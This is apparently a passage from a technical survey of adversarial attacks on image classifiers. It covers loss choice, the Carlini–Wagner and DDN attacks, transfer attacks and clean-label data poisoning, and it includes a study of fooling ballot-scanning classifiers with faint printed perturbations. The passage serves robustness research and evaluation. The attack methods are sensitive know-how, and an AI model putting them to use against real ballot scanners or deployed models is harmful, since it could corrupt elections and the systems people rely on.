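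Cross-entropy can fail even when the arithmetic is accurate, so numerical error, a proposed root cause, cannot explain every failure. Liu and colleagues compare two altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255. The first gives the true class a probability of 30.3% and the next class 20.2%, so the attack fails, with a loss of 1.196. The second gives the true class 34.7% and another class 57.5%, so the attack succeeds even though its loss is lower, at 1.057. All the scores lie between −1.5 and 3.4, far too close together to cause underflow.

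The problem in this case is the objective. Cross-entropy rises as the probability of the true class falls, even if the rest is spread over many wrong classes and none of them overtakes the true class. With ten classes, an attack is certain to have succeeded if the loss is above 2.30, because the true class then has a probability below 10%, and certain to have failed if the loss is below 0.69, because the true class then has more than half. Between these values, an attacker has to check the margin between the true class and the most likely wrong class. A search that keeps only the point with the highest loss may therefore miss an adversarial example.

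### The ballots after printing

Mahmood and colleagues also printed the doctored empty bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them again. Printing made the images darker and noisier, so they ran each scan through a small denoising network before classifying it. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 empty bubbles with a perturbation of 16/255, which they judged too faint to notice on paper.

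| Classifier | Before printing | After printing and scanning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT, a vision transformer | 0% | 13.6% |
| Twins, a vision transformer | 0% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 96.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% |
| Small network | 0% | 100% |

The raw-score attack fooled all six classifiers on every empty bubble before printing, but it never fooled two of them after printing. The linear model is a poor guide to the attack's effect because it misread 15.2% of the printed bubbles without any attack. A scanner using Twins would misread about one in six doctored bubbles, which could still matter in a close election.

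Accuracy sometimes rose with the budget here too. For ResNet-20, it went from 96.2% at 16/255 to 99.6% at 32/255, then fell to 80.4% at 64/255. Zero gradients don't explain this, because the raw-score attack had succeeded on all the digital images. The attack didn't account for the printer, the scanner or the noise-removing network, so it optimised the perturbation for a system other than the one that read the ballots. An attacker who included those stages in the optimisation might do much better.

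### Telling the causes apart

An attack that fails at a perturbation size of 255/255 has certainly missed an adversarial example. Researchers can identify the cause from the gradients and the final losses, but not from the failure rate alone.

| Cause | What happens | Test that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local optimum | The attack moves, then stops at a point that small steps can't improve | Repeat from many random starts and with longer steps; final losses differ widely and some runs succeed |
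| Flat region | The scores do not respond to small changes in the image | Compute the gradient of the raw-score margin in 64-bit arithmetic; it is still zero, and small random changes leave the scores the same |
| Numerical underflow | The scores respond, but the probability of the wrong class rounds to zero | Compare the two losses at the same image; the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero and the raw-score gradient is not |

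The check for zero gradients should come first because it needs only one gradient per image. Restarts are a poor substitute because a random start may land where the gradient is nonzero, which would make underflow look like a local optimum. Mahmood and colleagues add that a zero gradient can still appear later in the attack, so the check has to cover every step.

A raw-score loss or more precise arithmetic can fix underflow, but neither helps where the network's scores are flat. If a defence rounds each pixel to a few brightness levels, for example, the scores stay constant until a change is large enough to reach the next level, so the gradient is zero. The attacker has to take longer steps or replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

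For a landscape with many peaks, Qin and colleagues offer a more direct measurement. They search the region for the largest gap between the true loss and the straight-line prediction from the original image:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓL(x)|, over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, γ was around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more. A large value means that following the gradient may lead to a poor local optimum, though a curved loss can also have a single peak. A small value is reassuring only if the gradients are reliable. Qin and colleagues use 50 steps of PGD to find γ. In a network like the ballot classifiers, that search would also stall on a zero gradient, and the loss would look perfectly linear.

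## How much weight should an attack give to keeping the perturbation small?

PGD needs a budget before it starts. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation that works can drop the budget and minimise a sum instead:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term of the objective is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The second is a misclassification loss f, which stays positive while the attack fails, multiplied by the penalty constant c. A larger c gives more weight to causing the error and less to keeping the perturbation small, so the best choice is usually the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds. That value varies so much between images that these attacks spend most of their computation searching for it.

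Szegedy and colleagues used a sum of this kind in 2013 because finding the closest image with a chosen label directly was too hard. Their loss was the cross-entropy for the chosen label, and their c multiplied the distance. They noted that the method is exact for convex (bowl-shaped) losses but only approximate for neural networks. They describe a search for the smallest c that produces the label, but because their c multiplies the distance, the largest such c gives the smallest perturbation. From here on, c multiplies the loss.

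### An example with one number

Suppose the attacker can change only one number, δ, and the attack succeeds once δ reaches 1. With the loss max(0, 1 − δ), the sum to minimise is

δ² + c · max(0, 1 − δ)

When δ is below 1, the slope of this sum is 2δ − c, which is zero at δ = c/2. If c is less than 2, the minimum is at δ = c/2, which is below 1, so the attack fails however good the search is. If c is 2 or more, the sum falls until δ = 1 and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at exactly δ = 1 whether c is 2 or 1,000.

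A search moves toward that minimum in steps, and c affects their length. Plain gradient descent changes δ by the slope times a learning rate, here 0.01. Starting from 0 with c = 3, δ first passes 1 on the 55th step, at 1.006. With c = 1,000, the first step takes δ to 10. The loss is zero there, so only the distance term acts, and each further step shrinks δ by 2%. After another 113 steps, δ is down to 1.02. The next step takes it just below 1, where the loss is positive again, and the one after that takes it to about 11.

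If both searches stop after 25 steps, δ has reached only 0.59 when c = 3, and the attack fails. When c = 1,000, the attack succeeds, but δ is 6.2, about six times larger than necessary.

Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running average of gradient sizes, prevents the huge first step. At the same learning rate, its first step is 0.01 for any c. With c = 1,000 and Adam's usual settings, δ reaches 1 after about 100 steps and overshoots only to about 1.1. But the running average still includes the earlier gradients of about 1,000, so the distance term's gradient of about 2 moves δ so slowly that it takes more than a thousand steps to get back to 1.

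### The Carlini and Wagner attack

For a target label t, Carlini and Wagner use a loss based on the logits z:

f(x′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ)

The loss f is zero once the target has the highest score, though an optional confidence setting can require a larger lead. In the earlier example with scores of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", f is 2 if the target is "dog" and 3 if it is "fox". The untargeted version equals the margin when the margin is positive and zero otherwise.

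They chose this loss after comparing seven on MNIST. With random targets, it always succeeded, and its perturbations had a mean ℓ2 length of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations had a mean length of 4.35. A loss that required the target's probability to reach one half succeeded only 55% of the time.

They explain that a fixed c works only if the two terms stay in proportion during the search. Between the original image and an adversarial example, the target's logit rises roughly in a straight line, so its gradient stays fairly constant. The target's probability stays near zero for most of the way, then rises sharply. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and ½ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is about half a million times too large at the end.

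Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* shows that the target's cross-entropy has a strong gradient while the network is confident in another class, and loses it only when the network becomes confident in the target. Cross-entropy is weak in this kind of attack for a different reason: it never reaches zero. If the loss in the one-number example is replaced with log(1 + e^(1−δ)), the cross-entropy for two classes whose scores tie at δ = 1, the minimum is at 1 only when c is 4. When c is 1,000, the minimum is at about 5.5, so even a perfect search returns a perturbation larger than necessary.

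The attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner do this by searching over a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Writing each pixel value as p = (tanh(w) + 1)/2 keeps it between 0 and 1, so any w gives a valid image. One alternative is to clip the image after each step, which can disrupt optimisers that use momentum. Another is to clip inside the objective, where a value pushed past the limit has a zero gradient and can get stuck. With the logit loss and random targets, the mean perturbation length was 3.47 for the tanh method, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective. The tanh method therefore had no clear advantage over clipping after each step. It also makes very dark and very bright pixels hard to change, because p changes with w at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is about 25 times higher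 at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01.

The attack chooses c by binary search. It tries the value halfway between a lower and an upper limit, and that value becomes the new upper limit if the attack succeeds or the new lower limit if it fails. In the one-number example, with limits of 0 and 16 and perfect optimization at each value, it would try 8, 4 and 2, which succeed, then 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which fail. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c and 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 steps per attack. Plain gradient descent and Adam found equally good solutions, but Adam needed far fewer steps.

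Binary search assumes that a larger c never turns a success into a failure, which is true if every minimisation is perfect. Let δ₁ be the best perturbation for c₁ and δ₂ the best for a larger c₂, with losses f₁ and f₂. Each has the lowest sum at its own constant:

‖δ₁‖₂² + c₁f₁ ≤ ‖δ₂‖₂² + c₁f₂

‖δ₂‖₂² + c₂f₂ ≤ ‖δ₁‖₂² + c₂f₁

Adding these gives (c₂ − c₁)(f₂ − f₁) ≤ 0, so f₂ can't exceed f₁. The first inequality then shows that δ₂ is at least as long as δ₁. An imperfect search can break this rule by failing at a large c even though it would have succeeded at a smaller one. The binary search then moves to even larger values of c, just as a binary search over budgets can move away from a band of successful perturbations.

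### Too little weight on the error, or too much

Carlini and Wagner tested their attack on MNIST with values of c, the weight given to misclassification relative to perturbation size, from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger than necessary. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

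No single c suits a whole dataset. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) recorded the best c the attack found for each MNIST image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often needed larger values.

They also measured the effect of a less thorough search. The table gives MNIST results for attacks that must produce the hardest wrong label for each image. The mean lengths include only successful attacks.

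| Search | Success rate | Mean ℓ2 length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One value of c, 100 steps | 31.7% | 2.61 |
| Four values of c, 25 steps each | 69.9% | 5.01 |
| Nine values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 100% | 2.54 |

With one value of c, the attack mostly failed. Trying four values more than doubled the success rate, but the perturbations were about twice as large as those from the full search.

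When a test sets a budget for the size of the perturbation, an attack fails on any image where it exceeds that budget, even if a smaller perturbation would have worked. On the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack with the full search fooled the network on every image, but at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 it left accuracy at 73.0%. Adding the results of two other attacks reduced accuracy to 67.3%, so the Carlini–Wagner attack missed an adversarial example within the budget for at least 5.7% of the images.

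More steps can't always repair an oversized perturbation. Carlini and Wagner observe that with a large c, the first steps greedily follow whatever direction reduces the loss fastest and ignore distance. Suppose that in the one-number example the attack succeeds between 1 and 2 and again above 8, and the loss rises and then falls in between. With c = 1,000, the first step still lands at 10. The distance term pulls δ back towards 8, but just below 8 the loss pushes it back up, so the search never reaches the much smaller solution at 1. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner restart the search from random points no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

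### Replacing the constant with a radius

Rony and colleagues' decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack has no penalty constant. It takes a fixed-length step along the cross-entropy gradient, then projects the perturbation onto a sphere around the original image. If the current image fools the network, the sphere's radius shrinks by 5%; otherwise it grows by 5%. Near the decision boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure, and each pair of changes multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, which makes the search gradually finer.

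In the one-number example, DDN's default starting radius of 1 happens to be the right answer. The radius grows to 1.05, where the attack succeeds, then shrinks to 0.9975, where it fails, and by the 39th step the attack has succeeded at 1.001. If the starting radius were 10, the attack would need about 45 steps to shrink it to 1, but it would never make a leap like the one that c = 1,000 caused.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the full Carlini–Wagner search took more than 35 hours and found perturbations with a median ℓ2 length of 0.40. DDN with 1,000 steps took about 1.6 hours and found perturbations with a median length of 0.32. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner search found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN, at 1.41 against 1.43. Using a fixed constant made the search much slower but did not always make the perturbations much larger.

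### How much of the gap comes from the penalty?

Brendel and colleagues compared both attacks with their boundary-following attack, which also needs no c. It starts from the nearest test image that the network puts in another class, then finds the boundary between that image and the original by halving the interval between them up to ten times. Each later step moves as close to the original as possible while staying on a flat estimate of the boundary, inside the pixel range and within a maximum step length. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations for untargeted attacks.

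| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Boundary-following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, with a provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

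On the first network, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were almost three times as long as those of the boundary-following attack. On four of the six networks, though, the difference was at most 0.03, and on the last two the Carlini–Wagner attack beat DDN. This suggests that the penalty itself was not the main cause of the large gap on the first network, because it would probably have produced large gaps on the others too.

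The length of the search seems to matter more. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same adversarially trained MNIST network with up to 10,000 steps for each of nine values of c, and the median perturbation was 2.11. That closes more than half of the gap between 3.24 and 1.15 without changing the objective. Brendel and colleagues tried as many as 96 settings for the attack, but their sensitivity tests used only 1,000 steps per run, and their main comparison probably did too. The two papers may have used different test images, so this estimate is rough.

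Removing the constant doesn't close the rest of the gap. DDN's median on this network was 1.59 in one paper and 1.90 in the other, well above 1.15. Like the Carlini–Wagner attack, DDN starts at the original image, while the boundary-following attack stays near the decision boundary. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable there, and that attacks can get stuck on masked gradients when they cross regions far from the boundary. In the long runs by Rony and colleagues, replacing the penalty with a radius improved the result by only 0.21. Most of the gap therefore probably came from too short a search and a poor starting point, with the penalty making the search slower and harder to tune. Setting the learning rate ten times too high or too low made the Carlini–Wagner attack almost 50% worse, whereas changing the boundary-following attack's step limit a hundredfold made that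 attack less than 15% worse.

### Attacks compared on equal terms

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with a limit of 2,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, it matches the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The table gives ℓ2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks for the best version of DDN and the best and worst versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack from five software libraries.

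| Network | Best of all attacks | DDN | Carlini–Wagner, best version | Carlini–Wagner, worst version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 98.9% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 65.3% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 98.4% | 96.6% | 95.5% | 68.8% |
| Adversarial training with calibrated confidence | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.2% | 44.8% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8% | 83.2% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
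| Certified defence | 88.7% | 88.7% | 60.3% | 44.0% |

On the first three networks, the best Carlini–Wagner version came within three points of the best attack, even though it had to split its queries among several values of c. The choice of library made a much larger difference. For example, one library computed the gradients of the two scores separately, which took two backward passes per step instead of one. On the last two networks, the method itself did worse. No single version was best on all five networks, and the one with the highest average scored about 82%, against 93% for DDN.

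Auto-PGD needs a fixed budget, so Cinà and colleagues ran it inside a search that doubled the budget after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed the range. It tied with DDN on average, which suggests that a search over budgets can work as well as an attack designed to minimise the perturbation. Nearly all the leading attacks rescaled the gradient so that its size did not determine the step length, and most shortened their steps as they ran.

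The boundary-following attack came last or nearly last in the ℓ2 tests, which seems to contradict Brendel and colleagues. But on the undefended network, the tested version most likely failed to find a misclassified image to start from. It computed no gradients, and its 5.4% success rate was about the share of images that the network already got wrong. Brendel and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from real images of other classes.

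Other recent attacks keep a weighted sum but adjust the weight during a single run. Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) and ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian method, give the error more weight while the attack is failing and less once it succeeds, so they don't need a separate run for every c. ALMA scored 98.4% on the network trained with data augmentation, the best result on that network, but only 37.6% on the one that obscures gradients. Scionis and colleagues left the Carlini–Wagner attack out of their 2026 pool, and their ℓ2 ensembles combined ALMA and PDGD with a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own radius.

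## Do larger perturbations work better against a model the attacker cannot inspect?

Larger perturbations usually work better, but extra size does not make up well for a poorly chosen direction. A larger budget still allows every perturbation that fooled the target at a smaller one. In a transfer attack, however, the attacker submits the perturbation that works best on a surrogate model, and this choice is not guaranteed to work better on the target as the budget grows. Transfer success can therefore fall even when the search works correctly.

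The linear classifier gives a rough idea of what a poor direction costs. Suppose the target has weights w, and the attacker changes every pixel value by ε, using signs taken from the surrogate. Let q be the share of the total weight ‖w‖₁ that belongs to values with the right sign. The right signs lower the margin by qε‖w‖₁ and the wrong ones raise it by (1 − q)ε‖w‖₁, so the image reaches the target's decision boundary at

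ε = r∞(x) / (2q − 1)

In the earlier example with 3,072 equal weights, the threshold r∞(x) was just under 5 levels. An attacker who gets 60% of the signs right needs about 25 levels, and one who gets 55% right needs about 50. If only half are right, the perturbation is no better than noise, and no size is enough. For ℓ2 perturbations, the required length is r₂(x)/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the best direction for the target. A larger perturbation can make up for an imperfect direction if the direction is better than chance and the target stays roughly linear over the longer distance.

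### Fitting the surrogate too closely

A search with many steps can make the perturbation's direction more effective against the surrogate but less effective against other models. In 2017, Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16 levels and tested them on three other ImageNet networks. The table gives their success rates.

| Attack | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
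| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative method, 10 steps | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Iterative method with momentum, 10 steps | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The plain iterative method fooled the surrogate, Inception v3, on every image, but its adversarial examples transferred to other models less often than those made in a single step. Transfer success fell gradually as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10. Dong and colleagues compare this with overfitting in training. Networks that learn the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also makes errors in small regions of input where the others do not, and a greedy search on the surrogate easily ends up in one of those regions.

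Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum of past ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack then steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁. With μ = 1, the value that worked best, every past gradient counts equally. This steadies the direction but can also increase the perturbation's ℓ2 length. If the gradient at one pixel value keeps alternating between +1 and −1, ten plain steps of 1.6 levels cancel out. With momentum, the sum alternates between 1 and 0, so the value moves on every other step and ends 8 levels from where it started. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the greater length may explain part of the improvement, although both attacks have the same ℓ∞ budget.

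Their results with several surrogates are better evidence of overfitting. A perturbation that has to fool three networks can't depend on the peculiarities of one, and when they averaged the logits of three networks to attack a fourth, the plain iterative method beat FGSM whichever of the four was held out. On Inception v3, for example, it succeeded 72.1% of the time, against 45.7% for FGSM.

Taking more steps can improve transfer, even with one surrogate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that five steps usually transferred better than one at a budget of 15 levels, especially between similar networks. With DenseNet-161 as the target, going from one step to five raised the success rate from 38.5% to 73.6% when the surrogate was DenseNet-121, but lowered it from 13.8% to 11.7% when the surrogate was VGG-13. The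 five-step attack succeeded 58.7% of the time from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, but only 15.9% in the opposite direction. The similarity of two networks' decision boundaries is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain transfer.

### A larger budget on ImageNet

When Dong and colleagues raised the maximum perturbation from 1 to 40 levels, the success rates of all three attacks against ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly, fastest for the attack with momentum. The iterative attacks also took more steps at larger sizes, but the increase in size outweighed any harm the extra steps did to the plain iterative attack's success.

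The linear formula suggests why FGSM kept improving against ResNet-152 at budgets where it was getting worse against Inception v3. If a step's direction is only partly right for the target, the step must be longer to reach the boundary, so a step that overshoots on the surrogate may be about the right length for another network.

### Directions that size cannot rescue

Wu and colleagues used one photograph of a table lamp to test which parts of a gradient transfer between models. They averaged ResNet-34's gradients over 1,000 noisy copies of the image, then split the gradient at the original image into a part along this average and a part perpendicular to it. A small perturbation along either part changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small perturbation along the average also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large one along the perpendicular part did not.

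Their explanation is that the loss landscape has fine ripples that differ from network to network. Averaging gradients removes the ripples and leaves the broader slope that accurate networks share. With the perturbation budget unchanged at 15 levels, averaging raised the attack success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152, and from 14.3% to 33.5% between VGG-13 and ResNet-152.

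The step size α also affects transfer. For targeted attacks with a budget of 20 levels, Wu and colleagues found that a step of about 15 transferred best. They averaged the results over three groups of surrogates and counted a success when the chosen label was among the target model's top five answers, because few attacks made it the top answer. Running the attack for longer reduced transfer success with steps of 5 levels but increased it with large steps.

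They suggest that short steps settle into a solution specific to the surrogates, while long steps keep the search moving, though they say they don't fully understand the effect. Long steps may also leave more pixel values near their limits, which would increase the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. The budget never changed, so the result doesn't show that a smaller perturbation transfers better than a larger one. It also doesn't set a rule for untargeted attacks, which need shorter steps according to Wu and colleagues.

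### Demanding more confidence from the surrogate

An attacker can also push the image further past the surrogate's decision boundary, so that it still fools a model whose boundary lies elsewhere. The Carlini–Wagner objective has a confidence setting for this, which sets the lead that the wrong class must have over every other class in the surrogate's logits. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, varied this lead on 1,000 MNIST digits. They attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, using three undefended networks of the same design as surrogates. They compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with the elastic-net attack, which adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the penalty on size.

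| Required lead | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | Elastic-net, targeted | Elastic-net, untargeted | Mean ℓ2 length, elastic-net, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.9% | 27.4% | 39.9% | 3.21 |
| 30 | 69.4% | 71.3% | 85.8% | 94.5% | 5.18 |
| 50 | 92.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 7.71 |
| 70 | 34.8% | 99.0% | 67.2% | 99.8% | 10.36 |

Transfer success rose with confidence in every column up to a lead of 50. At 70, the untargeted attacks' success rates hardly changed, but both targeted attacks failed far more often, even though the measured size of the successful perturbations kept rising.

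The cause is uncertain. The images may have reached the required lead on the surrogates but failed to transfer, or the search may not have found any image with so large a lead for the chosen digit, in which case the attack failed before it reached the target. Sharma and Chen don't report success on the surrogates, which would show which explanation is right. The average lengths don't show this either, because they cover only successful examples.

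A failed search seems somewhat more likely, because a lead of 70 is easier to reach when the attacker can accept any wrong digit, and the untargeted attacks did not become less successful. But this isn't decisive, because an untargeted attack also succeeds if the target model outputs a wrong digit that the attacker wasn't aiming for.

The same experiments show more directly that a larger budget may bring no benefit. Sharma and Chen ran PGD on the surrogates with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Its best targeted success rate was 68.5%, at a budget of 0.6, and none of the four larger budgets beat that. A budget of 1.0 allows any change to the image, so the attacker could have submitted a real picture of the chosen digit, yet PGD still failed on at least 31.5% of the digits.

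### Exchanging direction for size

Intermediate-level attacks optimize a trade-off between the perturbation's direction and its size. Huang, Katsman and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* that the surrogate's direction is only a rough guide to what fools other models, so an attacker should deviate from it somewhat if that allows a larger perturbation. The pixel budget limits the perturbation's size in the image, but two perturbations of the same pixel size can change a layer's outputs by very different amounts, so the attacker can make this trade inside the network.

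The attack has two stages. First, an ordinary attack produces an adversarial image, and the attacker records the change u that it causes in the outputs of one chosen layer. The second stage starts again from the original image and looks for a perturbation within the same pixel budget whose change v at that layer makes the dot product as large as possible:

v · u = ‖v‖₂ ‖u‖₂ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two changes. Doubling the length of v helps as long as it turns v by less than 60°. The cosine of 60° is one half, so a larger turn more than cancels the gain in length.

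On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-18 and tested them on GoogLeNet. Twenty steps of the momentum attack reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 45.1%, and replacing the last ten with ten steps of the second stage reduced it to 37.7%. Following the Carlini–Wagner attack with the second stage lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 57.3%. This probably overstates the second stage's benefit, because the Carlini–Wagner attack is designed to keep the perturbation small, whereas the second stage can change each pixel by the maximum allowed.

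They also tried an objective with separate terms for length and direction and an adjustable weight between them. It lowered the targets' accuracy by only about one more percentage point, and the best weight differed from model to model. The plain dot product seems to balance length and direction well enough.

The choice of layer made more difference, and a layer in the later middle of the network usually worked best. Huang and colleagues found that the surrogate's perturbation agreed more closely in later layers with one that fooled all four of their networks. But the last layers are a poor choice. The surrogate's boundary is exactly flat there, while the boundary that different networks share probably isn't, so the attack again fits the surrogate too closely. When Huang and colleagues added layers to the end of ResNet-18, transfer declined less towards the end if the added layers were nonlinear,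 which supports this explanation.

### Robust targets and recent attacks

More recent measurements confirm that larger perturbations work better, but they help little against a robust target. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested transfer attacks on ImageNet at three ℓ∞ budgets, with a WideResNet-50 trained on ordinary images as the surrogate. They kept the step size at 2/255 and the number of steps at 10, so their results isolate the effect of the budget better than those of Dong and colleagues. In the table, Admix is an attack that blends other pictures into the image while computing gradients, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer trained with adversarial training and heavy data augmentation.

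| Attack | Target | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 57.8% | 77.3% | 88.8% |
| Admix | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 77.9% | 93.0% | 98.3% |
| Momentum | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Admix | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 14.2% |
| Momentum | Swin-L | 0.6% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Admix | Swin-L | 0.9% | 2.0% | 5.1% |

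Each of the two increases in perturbation budget raised the success rate of all ten transfer attacks against all nine robust models. Curl and colleagues found that transfer attacks on medical images succeeded about as often with large perturbations as with small ones. This looks like an exception, but mistakes that the networks made without any attack may explain it.

On the ordinary network, each step up in perturbation size raised the success rate by less than the one before, because the network already misclassified most images, while on the robust networks each step raised it by more. Both patterns would fit an S-shaped curve, with the robust networks still near the bottom at 16/255. The straight line that Dong and colleagues saw may be the middle of such a curve.

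The robust models do have adversarial examples at these sizes. AutoAttack, which uses the target's own gradients, fooled Swin-L on 26% of the images at 4/255. None of the ten transfer attacks reached 7%, even with perturbations four times as large (16/255), mainly because they did not find a good direction for the perturbation.

Against a robust target, changing the surrogate can help more than enlarging the perturbation. Djilani and colleagues tested Ghost Networks, an attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections to imitate a collection of different models. With an ordinary surrogate, its success against the robust model Swin-L was 0.5% at 4/255 and 3.6% at 16/255. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it reached 8.2% at 4/255. Gradients of robust models also agreed better with those of other robust models, even across different designs. Against an ordinary ResNet-50,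 however, the robust surrogate lowered the attack's success at 4/255 from 49.4% to 18.0%, so an attacker needs some idea of how robust the target is before choosing a surrogate.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (Mi, Zhong and Li, 2026) still treats overfitting to the surrogate as the main obstacle to transfer. At each step, its attack makes 20 copies of the current perturbation, sets a random 95% of the entries in each copy to zero and multiplies the rest by 35. It then updates the real perturbation, which stays within 16/255, using the average of the gradients at the resulting images. A change of 16 levels becomes 560 in these copies, more than twice the full pixel range, so the attack uses gradients from images far outside the limit on what the attacker can submit.

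Success also peaks at an intermediate value of this multiplier. With 90% of the entries set to zero, average success on other convolutional networks rose from 67.6% at a multiplier of 5 to 89.2% at 25, then fell to 73.6% at 50. The budget was the same throughout, so these figures do not measure the effect of submitting a larger perturbation.

A better search can make an attack much more successful at the same budget. In 2017, the momentum attack with ResNet-152 as its surrogate fooled two defended Inception networks 21.7% and 12.9% of the time at 16 levels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same budget, Mi and colleagues fooled the same networks 80.4% and 77.4% of the time. The two studies used different surrogates and test images, and part of the gain may come from perturbations that are longer in ℓ2. The defences date from 2017, and Mi and colleagues did not test their attack on models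 as robust as Swin-L.

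## How do perturbation strength and intact original features decide what a poisoned model learns?

Unlike a transfer attack, a poisoning attack works only if the model learns from the alteration during training. Training lowers the loss using any features that help. If the model can classify an altered picture of a bird from its original features, such as the wings and beak, learning the attacker's pattern does little to lower the loss further. To counter this, the attacker can strengthen the pattern or weaken the original features, and the two choices have different effects.

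### Memorising an example or learning a pattern

A model memorises a training example when it fits that example even though no pattern shared with other examples explains the label. A model can also learn a pattern that many poisoned images share, which it then applies to new images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) use this difference in *Mithridates* to distinguish backdoors from other targeted attacks. A backdoor has to generalise, so they test it on images outside the training set.

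A model can memorise a wrong label from very few images. Chen and colleagues made five copies of one person's photograph, added random noise of up to 5 levels to each pixel value, and labelled the copies as someone else. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. Photographs of other people did not cause this error.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, got a similar result with correct labels. In such a clean-label attack, every altered image still matches its label to a human eye. The attacker chooses a target image t, such as a particular fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. The attacker can't change t, so they start from a picture of a dog, b, and look for the poison p that minimises

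‖f(p) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖p − b‖₂²

Here f(x) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer computes the class scores. The first term makes the poison resemble the fish in these features, and the second keeps it looking like the dog. Since β multiplies the size of the change, a larger β gives a smaller perturbation, whereas a larger constant c in the Carlini–Wagner attack gives a larger one.

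Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an Inception v3 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to separate dogs from fish. One poison image per trial was enough to make the network misclassify the target in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The attack still worked when no pixel value could change by more than 2 levels. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Retraining did not change the features f, so the poison and the target stayed close together in feature space. Fitting the poison as a dog rotated the decision boundary by 23° on average, which put the target on the dog side too. Accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average.

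### Retraining the whole network

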